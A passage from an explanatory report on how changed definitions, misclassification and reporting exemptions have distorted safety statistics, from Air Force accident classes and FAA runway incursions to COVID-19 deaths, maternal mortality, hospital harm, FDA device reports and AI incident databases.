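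The counts in the other classes make this unlikely. If two accidents had moved down from A to B, three must have moved from B to C to leave 34 in Class B. For Class C to stay at 610, exactly three accidents costing between $50,000 and $60,000 must then have dropped out of it. Even with the gentle cost curve that fitted the American railroads' accidents, raising the cutoff by a fifth would have removed far more, roughly 50 or somewhat fewer because some Class C accidents qualify through injuries. More likely, the Air Force revised a few records as investigations finished and repair costs became clearer, although neither news report gives the reason.

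In fiscal 2020, the first year under the $2.5 million cutoff, the Air Force recorded 23 Class A accidents, 39 Class B and 549 Class C. The Class A count was up from 20, even though the cutoff was higher. Rauch cautioned against reading much into such small numbers, and a change of three could easily be chance.

Class C is more informative because it includes many more accidents. Its total fell by 10%, but flying hours fell by almost 11%, from 1.49 million to 1.33 million, partly because of the pandemic. The rate was therefore almost unchanged, at about 41 accidents per 100,000 hours in both years, although the higher cutoff should have lowered it. If the new cutoff removed about 9% of Class C accidents, as the railroads' curve suggests, the old definition would have given roughly 600 accidents in 2020 and a rate of about 45. The rate may therefore have risen by about a tenth under the old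 definition.

The combined total for the three classes, 611, was the lowest since at least 2011. Air Force Times warned that much of the drop was due to the fall in flying hours and that the new cutoffs might also have affected the figures. The combined rate rose from about 45 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 2019 to about 46. Air Force Times gave the rate as 0.46 per 100,000 hours, but that is the rate per 1,000 hours.

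### A published rule and an unexplained change

When the department changed its accident classes in 2009, it published the new definitions, the starting date and the reason in one short memo, and ordered a recalculation to keep the trend comparable over time. The casualty category added in 2026 appeared on a website over a weekend, after officials had blamed a technical fault for days. It had a starting date but no public definition. The House Democrats asked Hegseth for every rule the department used to assign a casualty to an operation, and for a record of every change to the totals since the war began and the reasons for it.

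Senator Tammy Duckworth responded with legislation, which ABC News covered in August in *Duckworth bill targets Pentagon's confusing accounting of Iran war casualties* (2026). In September, after the Washington Post's report, she and Representative Pat Ryan called on Congress to pass their bill, which would ban the Pentagon from manipulating casualty records.

Even so, an outsider can correct the casualty figures more easily than the accident figures. The July change moved casualties from one public page to another, so a reader who knows about both pages can add them up, though it is not certain that everyone on the second page was a casualty of the Iran war. Adding Class A to Class B does not recover the old Class A total, because Class B already contained dozens of less costly accidents. To compare 2020 with 2018, someone has to look up what each accident cost and reclassify them all.

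## How did new definitions and misclassification alter civil aviation figures?

Civil aviation in the United States separates accidents from incidents without a cost cutoff like the military's. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft receives "substantial damage", between the time the first person boards to fly and the time the last person leaves. Any other event that affects or could affect safety is an incident.

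Suppose two airliners hit the same turbulence, which throws one passenger on each flight against a seat. One passenger breaks a finger and the other breaks a wrist. Under the rule, any broken bone is a serious injury except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose, so the flight with the broken wrist counts as an accident and the other counts as an incident.

Damage counts as substantial only if it affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally need a major repair. The rule excludes, among other things, damage to a single engine, dented skin, small punctures, and damage to landing gear, tyres, brakes, flaps or wingtips. A wrecked engine on an airliner may therefore be only an incident, even if it costs millions of dollars, while a cracked wing spar on a small propeller plane is an accident. Investigators and engineers at the National Transportation Safety Board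 (NTSB) decide whether damage is substantial, according to *Accident or Incident?* (Hodges and Crookshanks, 2021).

Accidents are too rare to show a trend quickly, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, also counts several kinds of close call.

### Runway incursions: 370 or 891 in the same year

A runway incursion occurs, roughly, when something is on a runway and should not be. Until October 2007 the FAA counted one only if an aircraft was in potential conflict with something else. Shackelford's *FAA to use ICAO definition of runway incursion* gives the example of an aircraft that crosses an empty runway without permission, which the FAA used to call a "surface incident".

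For fiscal 2008 the FAA adopted the definition of a runway incursion used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The new definition, set out in the FAA's notice *Runway Safety Program* (2008), covers any aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly inside the zone protected for landings and take-offs. At least 20 definitions had been in use around the world, and a shared one would make it easier to find common causes.

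The table combines figures from the FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) and *Runway Safety* (2008), Krakowski's testimony to Congress as the FAA's air traffic chief.

| Fiscal year | Old definition | New definition | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 330 | 816 (estimate) | 2.5 |
| 2007 | 370 | 891 (estimate) | 2.4 |
| 2008, to mid-September | 388 | 953 | 2.5 |
| 2008, full year | not given | 1,009 | |

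Statisticians call the last column a comparability ratio, which is the count of the same events under a new definition divided by the count under the old one. The ratio was fairly stable here. The FAA could calculate the ratio because it had always recorded surface incidents, and it published recalculated totals back to fiscal 2005.

Under the new definition, incursions rose by 13% from 2007 to 2008. The rate per take-off and landing rose more, by 18%, because there was less traffic. Comparing the original count of 370 for 2007 with the 1,009 for 2008 would make it seem that incursions had nearly tripled.

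The FAA also grades incursions by severity, from Category A, a narrowly avoided collision, to Category D, which has no immediate safety consequences. Categories A and B kept their meanings in October 2007, but the new C combined the old C and D, and the new D consisted of former surface incidents. A chart of Category C or D that spans the change therefore compares different kinds of events. The change also reduced the share of incursions caused by controllers, since the added events were mistakes by pilots, drivers and pedestrians.

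The FAA announced that it would classify "certain less severe incidents" differently, according to AIN's *Washington report new runway incursion rules* (2007). In public it emphasised the number of category A and B incursions, which had fallen from 53 in fiscal 2001 to 24 in 2007. This was reasonable because these were the most dangerous events and their definition had not changed. But the numbers were small enough for chance to affect the trend. Five days before the end of fiscal 2008, Krakowski told Congress that the FAA was on track to equal or slightly improve on its safest year, with 23 serious incursions up to 15 September. The final figure was 25, one more than in 2007. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2008) noted that the rate had already risen by 5%.

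The FAA was less careful about exposure. Its 2009 report estimated that a person could take a commercial flight every day for 3,768 years without a serious incursion, while an FAA web page put the figure at more than 9,000 years. Both figures appear to be based on the nine serious incursions in fiscal 2008 that involved commercial aircraft. The higher figure seems to compare those nine incursions with all of the roughly 30 million American flights, including private ones, although only about 12 million were commercial.

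In a later report, GAO found that the rate of all incursions rose from 11 per million take-offs and landings in fiscal 2004 to 18 in 2010. GAO must have used recalculated figures for the earlier years, because the totals in the FAA's *Runway Safety Report 2007* give only about five per million.

### Controllers' errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

At the Dallas–Fort Worth approach control, a radar facility that guides aircraft into and out of the area's airports, the definitions stayed the same, but managers put events in the wrong categories. Controllers there generally had to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The facility was supposed to record an "operational error" if a controller let two aircraft get closer than 90% of the required distance, a "pilot deviation" if a pilot broke the rules, and a "non-event" if the aircraft had stayed far enough apart.

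Anne Whiteman, a controller there for 18 years, complained that colleagues and managers were covering up errors. In 2005 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, announced that an investigation had confirmed a seven-year cover-up. Managers had been taking controllers' word for what happened instead of replaying the radar and voice recordings. The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections, but the last one took place in June 2005.

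In 2007 Whiteman, by then a supervisor in the control tower, came forward again, along with a confidential source and a retired controller. Managers were now replaying the recordings but misclassifying what they found. In *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General describes how it checked this. Its team, which included controllers from a separate FAA oversight office, started with 12 events that the whistleblowers had identified, then went through hundreds of hours of recordings.

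Investigators found that managers had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, recording 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Of the 62, 52 were operational errors, and 15 of those belonged in the two most serious classes. The other 10 were "operational deviations", in which a controller let an aircraft enter another controller's airspace without coordination.

The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one the controller had been watching. FAA investigators from the regional office had told managers that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obvious operational errors, but the managers ignored the advice.

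The inspector general also found that 8 of the 32 events (25%) classified as pilot deviations at Dallas from March to July 2007 should have been classified as operational errors. The share at other approach controls was 3%, and at that rate Dallas would have had about one such misclassification. Honest mistakes are therefore an unlikely explanation, though eight is a small number.

The inspector general found compelling evidence that the misclassification was intentional but could not establish a specific reason for it. Pay was an unlikely motive, since raises depended on the FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, and one facility could hardly affect even the target for operational errors. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller.

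The review process also involved a conflict of interest, because the quality assurance manager who reviewed the classifications answered to the facility's managers, who had an interest in a low number of errors. In August 2007, while the investigation was under way, the FAA named Dallas its regional facility of the year, an award based partly on the number of operational errors.

Blaming a pilot for an event also removed it from the FAA's severity figures. The agency graded controllers' errors by how close the aircraft came to each other and had targets for reducing the worst ones, but it had no grades or targets for pilot deviations in the air. In *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), the inspector general applied the same scale to 478 pilot deviations and estimated that a third would have been in the two most serious classes. The FAA rejected a recommendation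 to grade them, saying it already adjusted pilots' punishments to the seriousness of the violation.

The same audit examined 372 events at other facilities and found only three misclassified. It projected that between one and seven pilot deviations outside Dallas in all of fiscal 2007 should have been classified as operational errors. The earlier investigation had found a higher rate, with 14 misclassified events in less than five months, perhaps because it also counted operational deviations. Dallas was exceptional on either estimate.

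### Protected reporting and the 53% rise

After the Dallas report, the FAA said it was introducing a way for controllers to report their own mistakes without penalty, according to The Washington Times (2008). Aviation had used this approach for decades. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others since 1976. It removes identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement. Airlines have similar programmes for their staff.

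The controllers' version, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, was operating around Chicago by September 2008 and then spread. Managers cannot discipline a controller because of an accepted report. A panel of management, union and safety officials decides which reports to accept, and it rejects those that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, substance abuse or deliberate falsification.

Recorded operational errors then rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, after several years of little change. The FAA attributed most of the increase to the protected reports and to new software that detected aircraft flying too close together near airports. In 2011 the department's inspector general told the Senate that it was unclear whether controllers were making more errors or the FAA was recording more of them (Scovel, *Further Steps Are Needed To Address Challenges With the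 Management and Operations*, 2011).

His office's report *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) concluded more firmly that part of the rise was real. The centres that control high-altitude traffic had used automatic detection for years, so a new willingness to report should have made little difference there. Their errors still rose by 39%, from 353 to 489.

Another part of the increase came from reclassifying past landings, not from a change in safety. Southern California's approach control had a waiver that let aircraft land side by side at less than the normal distance. In 2010 an FAA oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified 147 earlier landings as operational errors. These landings accounted for 23% of the national increase.

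Without those landings, errors at all facilities other than the high-altitude centres rose 42%, from 881 to 1,251. Errors at the centres rose 39%, which suggests that protected reporting added fairly little. But the FAA had also acquired better tools for replaying events and become stricter about controllers who failed to notice when a pilot repeated an instruction wrongly. Either change could have raised the count at the centres too.

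The protected reports also explain less of the rise than they first appear to, because many never entered the official count. The inspector general found that about half described events missing from the FAA's main database. He recommended adding any unsafe separations they described to the total, but the FAA objected that this raised legal and technical problems and that its software already caught the vast majority of these events. The inspector general knew of no attempt to match the two sets of records. On balance, a substantial part of the rise was probably real, but nobody can say how much.

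The total for fiscal 2011 was almost the same, 1,895, but it depended on another reclassification. That August, a disabled airliner at Charlotte sat partly inside a runway's protected area while controllers cleared 157 take-offs and landings past it. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, which count as operational errors when a controller causes them. Senior officials then decided that safety had not suffered and reclassified them as non-events. If they had stayed in the total, errors would have risen by about 9% over the previous year. If the FAA had counted causes instead of individual take-offs and landings, the episode would have added one error to the total.

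In fiscal 2011 the FAA also adopted a new measure, the number of high-risk separation losses per 1,000 separation losses of all kinds. Its goal was 20 or fewer, and it recorded 24.5. Because the measure divides by all separation losses instead of by flights, more reports of minor losses improve the result. For example, 49 high-risk losses among 2,000 would give a figure of 24.5. Another 500 reports of minor losses would lower it to 19.6, and the FAA would meet its goal with the same number of high-risk losses.

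### The near misses before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists figures from various systems that had recorded encounters between aircraft near the airport before the collision. The figures cover only encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters, except for those from the FAA's near-collision database.

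| Record | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 |
| Airline pilots' protected reports | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' protected reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 |
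| NASA's confidential reports | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |
| FAA near-collision database | January 1987 – March 2021 | 30 |
| Army near-miss reports, which were voluntary | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 |

The two figures of 85 match by coincidence. The 15,214 events, which featured in many headlines, are not all near misses in the ordinary sense. Tightening the distances to 1,500 and 200 feet removes more than 99% of them. Many of the encounters may have been within the rules, because controllers at the airport relied heavily on "visual separation", in which a pilot agrees to watch for another aircraft and avoid it. The radar data do not show when pilots were doing this.

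Even so, the reporting systems missed many close encounters. The FAA defines a near midair collision as one in which aircraft come within 500 feet and could collide, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. Radar data from 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes. The near-collision database held 30 records for the area over 34 years, and the FAA stopped adding to it in 2021 because of a software change.

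One common indicator made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Near the airport, it issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But it does not issue them below 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The system gives milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them for later analysis, and PSA, the airline involved in the crash, did not require its pilots to report them.

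The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely combine its radar data to look for patterns. According to Gizmodo's *FAA could have prevented fatal D.C. plane collision, investigation finds*, investigators said the FAA reviewed near-collisions case by case. In 2022 it introduced a process for finding risks across many encounters, but withdrew it for revision after three months. Confidentiality added to the problem, since airlines and the pilots' union could see only some of the data, and only the army could see its own reports.

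The FAA had access to much more data, which NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it could have used "any time", FlightGlobal reported. The agency had also failed to act on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. A better definition would have made the pattern easier to find, but someone would still have had to look for it and respond.

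The hazard also existed whether or not a near miss had occurred. Using FAA charts and aerial measurements, and no incident reports, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner descending normally to runway 33. The gap would have been smaller if the helicopter had strayed towards the middle of the river. FAA rules required an annual review of the route chart, but the agency could not produce records of any.

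## How do medical definitions and reporting exemptions alter counts of death and injury?

A death is harder to overlook than a near miss, but someone still has to decide what caused it. In medicine, a doctor usually decides this when filling in the death certificate, and the instructions on the form can change a country's total for a given cause of death. Injuries to patients require more judgement, because hospital staff also have to decide whether an injury happened.

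### England's 28-day rule

In spring 2020, Public Health England needed a daily count of COVID-19 deaths. Death certificates are the usual standard because a doctor judges the cause, but they took about 11 days to reach the published figures. The agency instead checked death records for everyone who had tested positive, which took about three days. From the end of April, it counted everyone in England who died after testing positive, whatever the cause and however long afterwards. It chose this rule to avoid underestimating the toll, according to *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post on the blog of the agency's successor, the UK Health Security Agency.

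By summer the rule was working badly. Few people were dying of COVID-19, but the number who had ever tested positive kept growing, and some of them died of cancer or heart disease, as they would have in any year. Because the rule had no time limit, everyone who had tested positive would eventually have been counted as a COVID-19 death.

On 12 August the UK's four governments agreed to publish only deaths within 28 days of a positive test, a limit Scotland already used. The UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* gave the new UK total as 41,329. This was 5,377 (12%) lower than under the old rule, and the whole reduction came from England. Heneghan and Oke (2020) compared the English figures in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*.

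| Deaths in England | Any time after a positive test | Within 28 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total to 12 August 2020 | 42,072 | 36,695 | −13% |
| July 2020 | 2,086 | 574 | −72% |
| Reported on 11 August | 100 | 11 | −89% |
| Reported on 12 August | 72 | 15 | −79% |

The new rule changed the total only modestly but changed the recent trend greatly. Someone deciding in August whether to relax restrictions would have cared much more about the difference between 100 deaths a day and 11 than about the change in the total.

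The old rule counted people who had recovered and then died of something else, while the new 28-day limit left out people who took longer than that to die of COVID-19. Public Health England reviewed 4,219 deaths that a 28-day limit would exclude and found COVID-19 on 54% of the death certificates. If the certificates were right, the limit removed slightly more COVID-19 deaths than unrelated ones. A 60-day limit, with later deaths added if the certificate mentioned COVID-19, would have cut the total by only 1,668. England also published the count under this 60-day measure, but only weekly.

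Neither rule could count people who died without being tested. Tests were scarce in March and April 2020, particularly in care homes. *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* (Seghezzo, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34,008 death certificates mentioned COVID-19 in those two months, compared with 25,427 deaths within 28 days of a positive test.

In 2022 the 28-day count instead included many patients who died of other causes but happened to have tested positive, because the Omicron variant was milder, most people had some immunity, and infection was very common. Until then, COVID-19 had usually appeared on the death certificates of 80% to 90% of people in the count. The share fell to 55% by February 2022 and stayed between 40% and 50% for most of the year. The 28-day limit had not changed, but a larger share of the deaths it captured were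 from other causes, much as a fixed cost cutoff includes smaller accidents when prices rise.

Accidental injuries accounted for only 953 of about 177,000 deaths in the 28-day count. Among the unrelated deaths, dementia, heart disease and cancer were much more common causes.

From March 2020 to December 2022, the two methods gave similar totals, 183,618 from certificates and 177,253 from the 28-day rule. This was partly luck, because two large errors almost cancelled each other out. Seghezzo and colleagues matched the individual deaths and found only 144,886 in both counts. Nearly 39,000 deaths with COVID-19 on the certificate had no match in the 28-day count, and about 30,000 deaths in the 28-day count had no mention of COVID-19 on the certificate.

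Certificates are not a perfect standard either, because they depend on which conditions doctors are thinking about. In 2005, recorded deaths involving MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, jumped after press coverage and an instruction from the chief medical officer. Doctors may likewise have become less inclined to write down COVID-19 as the pandemic faded. But by 2023 the agency had less need for a fast figure. It made certificates its headline measure that January and stopped updating the 28-day count in July, as UKHSA's *Changes to the way we report on COVID-19 deaths* (2023) explains.

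### A tick box on American death certificates

The World Health Organization defines a maternal death as one during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy produced or made worse. This excludes accidents and unrelated illnesses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles American figures from death certificates, but the person who fills one in is often not an obstetrician and may not mention a recent pregnancy. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions* guide reports that, in older studies, the stated causes of death missed as many as half of maternal deaths.

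In 2003, a revised standard death certificate added a checkbox for whether a woman had been pregnant when she died or in the year before. States adopted it one at a time until 2017. Experts told ProPublica that a state's maternal death rate often doubled after the state added the checkbox.

Some of those extra deaths were real ones that certificates used to miss, and others were recording errors. In 2013, certificates for 147 people aged 85 or over had the box marked to show that they were pregnant or recently pregnant. When an event is rare, as these deaths are, even a low error rate can greatly inflate the total.

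Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020) measured the effect of the pregnancy checkbox for the CDC in *Evaluation of the pregnancy status checkbox on the identification of maternal deaths*. They took deaths from 2015 and 2016 that had counted as maternal in 47 states and the District of Columbia, and reclassified them as if the checkbox did not exist. The number of maternal deaths fell from 1,527 to 498, a comparability ratio of 3.07. The ratio was 2.15 for women under 25 and 14.14 for those aged 40 to 54.

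The national rate in 2016 was 21.8 deaths per 100,000 live births with the box and 8.7 without it. In 2002, before the box was added, the rate was 8.9. Adding the box could therefore account for the entire apparent rise, but the comparison does not show how many of the extra deaths were errors and how many were real.

The CDC published no official national maternal mortality rate for 2008 to 2017. When it resumed with the 2018 figures, it stopped relying on the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates for women aged 45 and over. Their deaths now count as maternal only if the stated causes mention pregnancy or a related condition.

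K.S. Joseph, an epidemiologist at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that this did not go far enough. They counted a death at any age as maternal only if the stated causes mentioned pregnancy. The official maternal death rate rose from 9.7 per 100,000 live births in 1999–2002 to 23.6 in 2018–2021, while the rate by their method barely changed, from 10.2 to 10.4.

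They also found signs that the box was bringing in unrelated deaths. Maternal deaths among women with cancer had risen 46-fold in twenty years, according to Elsevier's *Good News* (2024), a press release from the journal's publisher. Some of these deaths may belong in the count, because doctors sometimes delay or reduce cancer treatment during pregnancy, but this is unlikely to have become 46 times as common. Certificates that relied on the box were also more likely to list a single cause of death, which suggests that they were filled in hastily.

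The CDC disagreed, telling NPR (2024) that the researchers' methods were "known to produce a substantial undercount of maternal mortality". For example, if a pregnant woman dies of high blood pressure and the doctor writes only "hypertension", the stricter method misses a death that the pregnancy checkbox would catch.

Joseph accepted that his method probably undercounts maternal deaths, but said it was the best available way to tell whether the rate had risen. This defence is reasonable if the method misses about the same share of deaths every year. But if doctors had become less likely to write "pregnancy" among the causes because they had already ticked the box, the method would miss a growing share, which could hide a real increase.

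*Trends in Maternal, Fetal and Infant Mortality in the United States, 2000-2023* (Park, Bilinski and colleagues, 2025) compared states that already had the box with states that had not yet adopted it. It estimated that the box accounted for 66% of the rise between 2000 and 2019, leaving a real increase of 3.5 deaths per 100,000 live births. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the real change that runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 8.8.

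They also calculated a rate that leaves out the vague causes of death most affected by the box. This rate stayed between about 7 and 10 until 2021, when it jumped to 18.9, then returned to 10.2 in 2022. So the pandemic peak was real, but an average for 2018 to 2021, like the one Joseph's team used, can easily hide it.

Data from a separate CDC system support the same conclusion. Its medical epidemiologists review death certificates, linked birth records and other information on each death to decide whether pregnancy contributed. *Trends in Pregnancy-Related Mortality in the United States* (Njie, Hollier and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant change in trend from 2005 to 2018, a steep rise to 33.2 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2021, and a return to pre-pandemic levels by 2024.

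The reviewers' rate covers a full year after pregnancy, but the official rate covers only 42 days. According to a CDC report that ProPublica cited, about 30% of pregnancy-related deaths occurred after the 42-day limit, so the official rate should be well below the reviewers' rate. In 2021 the official rate was almost the same, at 32.9. This suggests the official count still included many unrelated deaths, although the comparison is rough because the reviewers usually leave out suicides and drug overdoses.

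The two sides now disagree less about the trend than their public argument implied. The CDC advises against comparing rates from before and after the pregnancy checkbox was introduced, which it calls a "disruptive break" in comparability. Its chief of mortality statistics mainly defended the finding that the rate has risen since 2018, and the other evidence supports him at least on the pandemic years. The level of the rate is still unsettled. The official rate for 2022 was 22.3 deaths per 100,000 live births, more than twice the adjusted rate of Park and colleagues, and the true rate probably lies between the two.

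Since 2023 the CDC has asked states to check ticked boxes with the doctor or against other records. About 26% of the records that states could verify in 2024 contained errors, according to CDC's *Maternal Mortality Data*, though many of these involved women aged 45 or over, whom the 2018 rule would have excluded anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (2026) shows that the official rate fell to 18.6 in 2023 and 17.9 in 2024. Better checking may explain part of that fall, but much of it was probably real, because the reviewers' rate fell over the same years.

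Black women have a much higher maternal death rate than white women under both the official count and the stricter one. The official 2024 rates were 44.8 for Black women and 14.2 for white women, according to *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data* (Tsai, 2026).

### What hospital staff count as harm

Every death produces a certificate, but a patient who survives a hospital infection or a bad drug reaction appears in the hospital's safety figures only if the hospital recognises and records the harm.

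The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice tested how often this happens. For the more recent study, reviewers examined the records of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2018. They found 299 cases of harm. In 2023 the inspectors asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these events, and 154 hospitals gave answers covering 266 of them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

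The hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events and had definitely captured 94, or about 35%. For the other 16%, it was unclear whether they had captured the event. Headlines saying that the hospitals missed "half" might therefore lead readers to assume, wrongly, that they had captured the rest.

In the earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the share was 14%. Hospitals have probably improved, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the 2012 study counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted events captured by any other surveillance system.

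The inspectors' own reviews of patient records showed that the rate of harm fell slightly. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The hospitals' systems alone would have made the rate seem to more than double over that period.

About seven in ten of the missing reports were due to what staff thought the word "harm" covered, and the rest were due to lapses. In 2012, hospital administrators said that staff had not considered 61% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

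The 2025 study found similar reasons for missed events. Staff did not regard 46% of them as harm because they were known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. It was not standard practice to report another 16% because they did not meet the hospital's own criteria.

Not reporting known side effects makes some sense. A patient can suffer one from a drug they need without anyone having made a mistake, and a busy nurse may see little point in filling in a form. But the inspectors judged that 43% of the harm in October 2018 was preventable. A hospital that never counts a known complication also can't tell whether its patients suffer it more often than patients elsewhere.

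The hospitals reported even fewer events to outside authorities. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. These are small numbers, but anyone relying on the required reports alone would have learned of five of the 266 events.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the main report of the 2025 study, recommended that two federal health agencies work with others to agree on common definitions and a classification of patient harm. Both agencies accepted the recommendation, but neither has carried it out yet. The inspectors also found that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after even fewer, so better definitions would not be enough to make patients safer.

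### Device reports outside the public database

Medical device manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally puts each report in a public database called MAUDE. But for about twenty years, the FDA let some manufacturers use "alternative summary reporting". According to Medical Device Network, they could send a private quarterly spreadsheet summarising common problems instead of filing a public report on each one.

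The exemption covered serious injuries and malfunctions for about 100 devices, including surgical staplers and breathing machines. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE. The FDA said the programme saved paperwork and was for issues already well known and well documented.

Two groups of journalists uncovered the reports. One of them, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), showed in late 2018 that makers of breast implants had used summaries to keep thousands of apparent injuries out of public view. Later FDA disclosures raised that number to more than 350,000, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

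In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the FDA's internal files under the programme since 2016, or roughly a thousand a day. It also interviewed Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler malfunction and then surveyed leading surgeons about it. More than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Kaiser Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* noted that even a recent head of the FDA had not known the programme existed.

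The FDA did receive these reports, as California's authorities would receive confidential reports on frontier models. But doctors and researchers used MAUDE to look for dangerous devices, and the exemption made it misleading. A problem had to be common to become well known, so the exemption tended to remove the most frequent problems from public view. A surgeon comparing two staplers could have found fewer reports about the one that failed more often. Because deaths stayed in MAUDE while the exempted injuries did not, a device's problems could look rarer and more often fatal than they were.

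The FDA's commissioner at first said he had no immediate plans to release the data, according to Kaiser Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*. Within months the agency announced it would end the programme, and in June 2019 it published the old files. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* gave a figure of 5.7 million incidents, while ICIJ counted more than 6 million reports.

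Researchers can now look up what the summaries contained, but the change makes 2019 a break in the MAUDE series. Once a manufacturer has to file public reports on problems it used to summarise privately, the public total for its device should rise, even if the device fails no more often. The FDA also confirmed that it had created a separate "registry exemption" without public notice, according to Becker's Spine Review's *FDA recorded 1.1M medical device-related injuries in internal reporting system*.

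### Malfunctions in AI-enabled devices

MAUDE also takes reports about devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its main categories are death, injury and malfunction. Under the FDA's rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. This category suits a surgical stapler better than software, because a stapler that jams has plainly malfunctioned and the surgeon using it knows at once.

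Suppose instead that a program detects 90 of every 100 strokes, as its manufacturer specified. Each of the ten misses could leave a patient disabled, but the program meets its specification, so it is unclear whether any of the misses is a malfunction. Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the program starts to miss 20 strokes in every 100. It no longer meets its specification, but nobody can tell which of the 20 it would have missed anyway. The fault is visible only in the miss rate, which individual reports do not provide.

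Many of the misses might never lead to a report. A doctor who finds the stroke an hour later may attribute the miss to the program's known limits, just as hospital staff left many harms unrecorded because they considered them known complications. If the doctor spots the stroke on the scan straight away, there is no injury to report. A faulty update could also reach hundreds of hospitals at once, and staff at each might see only one or two odd results and think little of them. To distinguish a bad update from an ordinary run of misses, an analyst would need to know which version of the software was running in each case, how many scans that version had read, and how many of the patients scanned turned out to have had a stroke.

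## What do AI incident databases count?

Medical device manufacturers must report serious malfunctions to the FDA, but most companies that build or use AI have no similar duty. Much of the public evidence about AI failures therefore comes from databases compiled by volunteers, researchers and news-sorting software. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report that, as of about May 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) listed 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) listed 14,530 incidents and hazards. They believe that the two databases draw on many of the same sources. If so, much of the tenfold difference probably comes from how each database selects events and what it counts as a single event.

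Researchers use two other collections. The AIAAIC repository, whose name stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which has no reports of its own, uses large language models to sort AIID's reports into categories, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

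| | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Count if they could cause harm | Count as "hazards" | Same as AIID |
| Proof of harm | An allegation is enough | Potential harm is enough, but the event must be public | Actual harm for an incident, plausible harm for a hazard | Same as AIID |
| AI's role | The harm probably would not have happened the same way without it | Any link to AI, algorithms or automation | Its development, use or malfunction led to harm, even indirectly | Same as AIID |
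| Source of reports | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Includes public submissions | Software that collects and sorts news | AIID |
| Latest total | Numbered up to 1618 (end of July 2026) | Over 1,000 (an older, undated figure) | About 18,935 (10 November 2026) | None of its own |

### Near misses, allegations and AI's role

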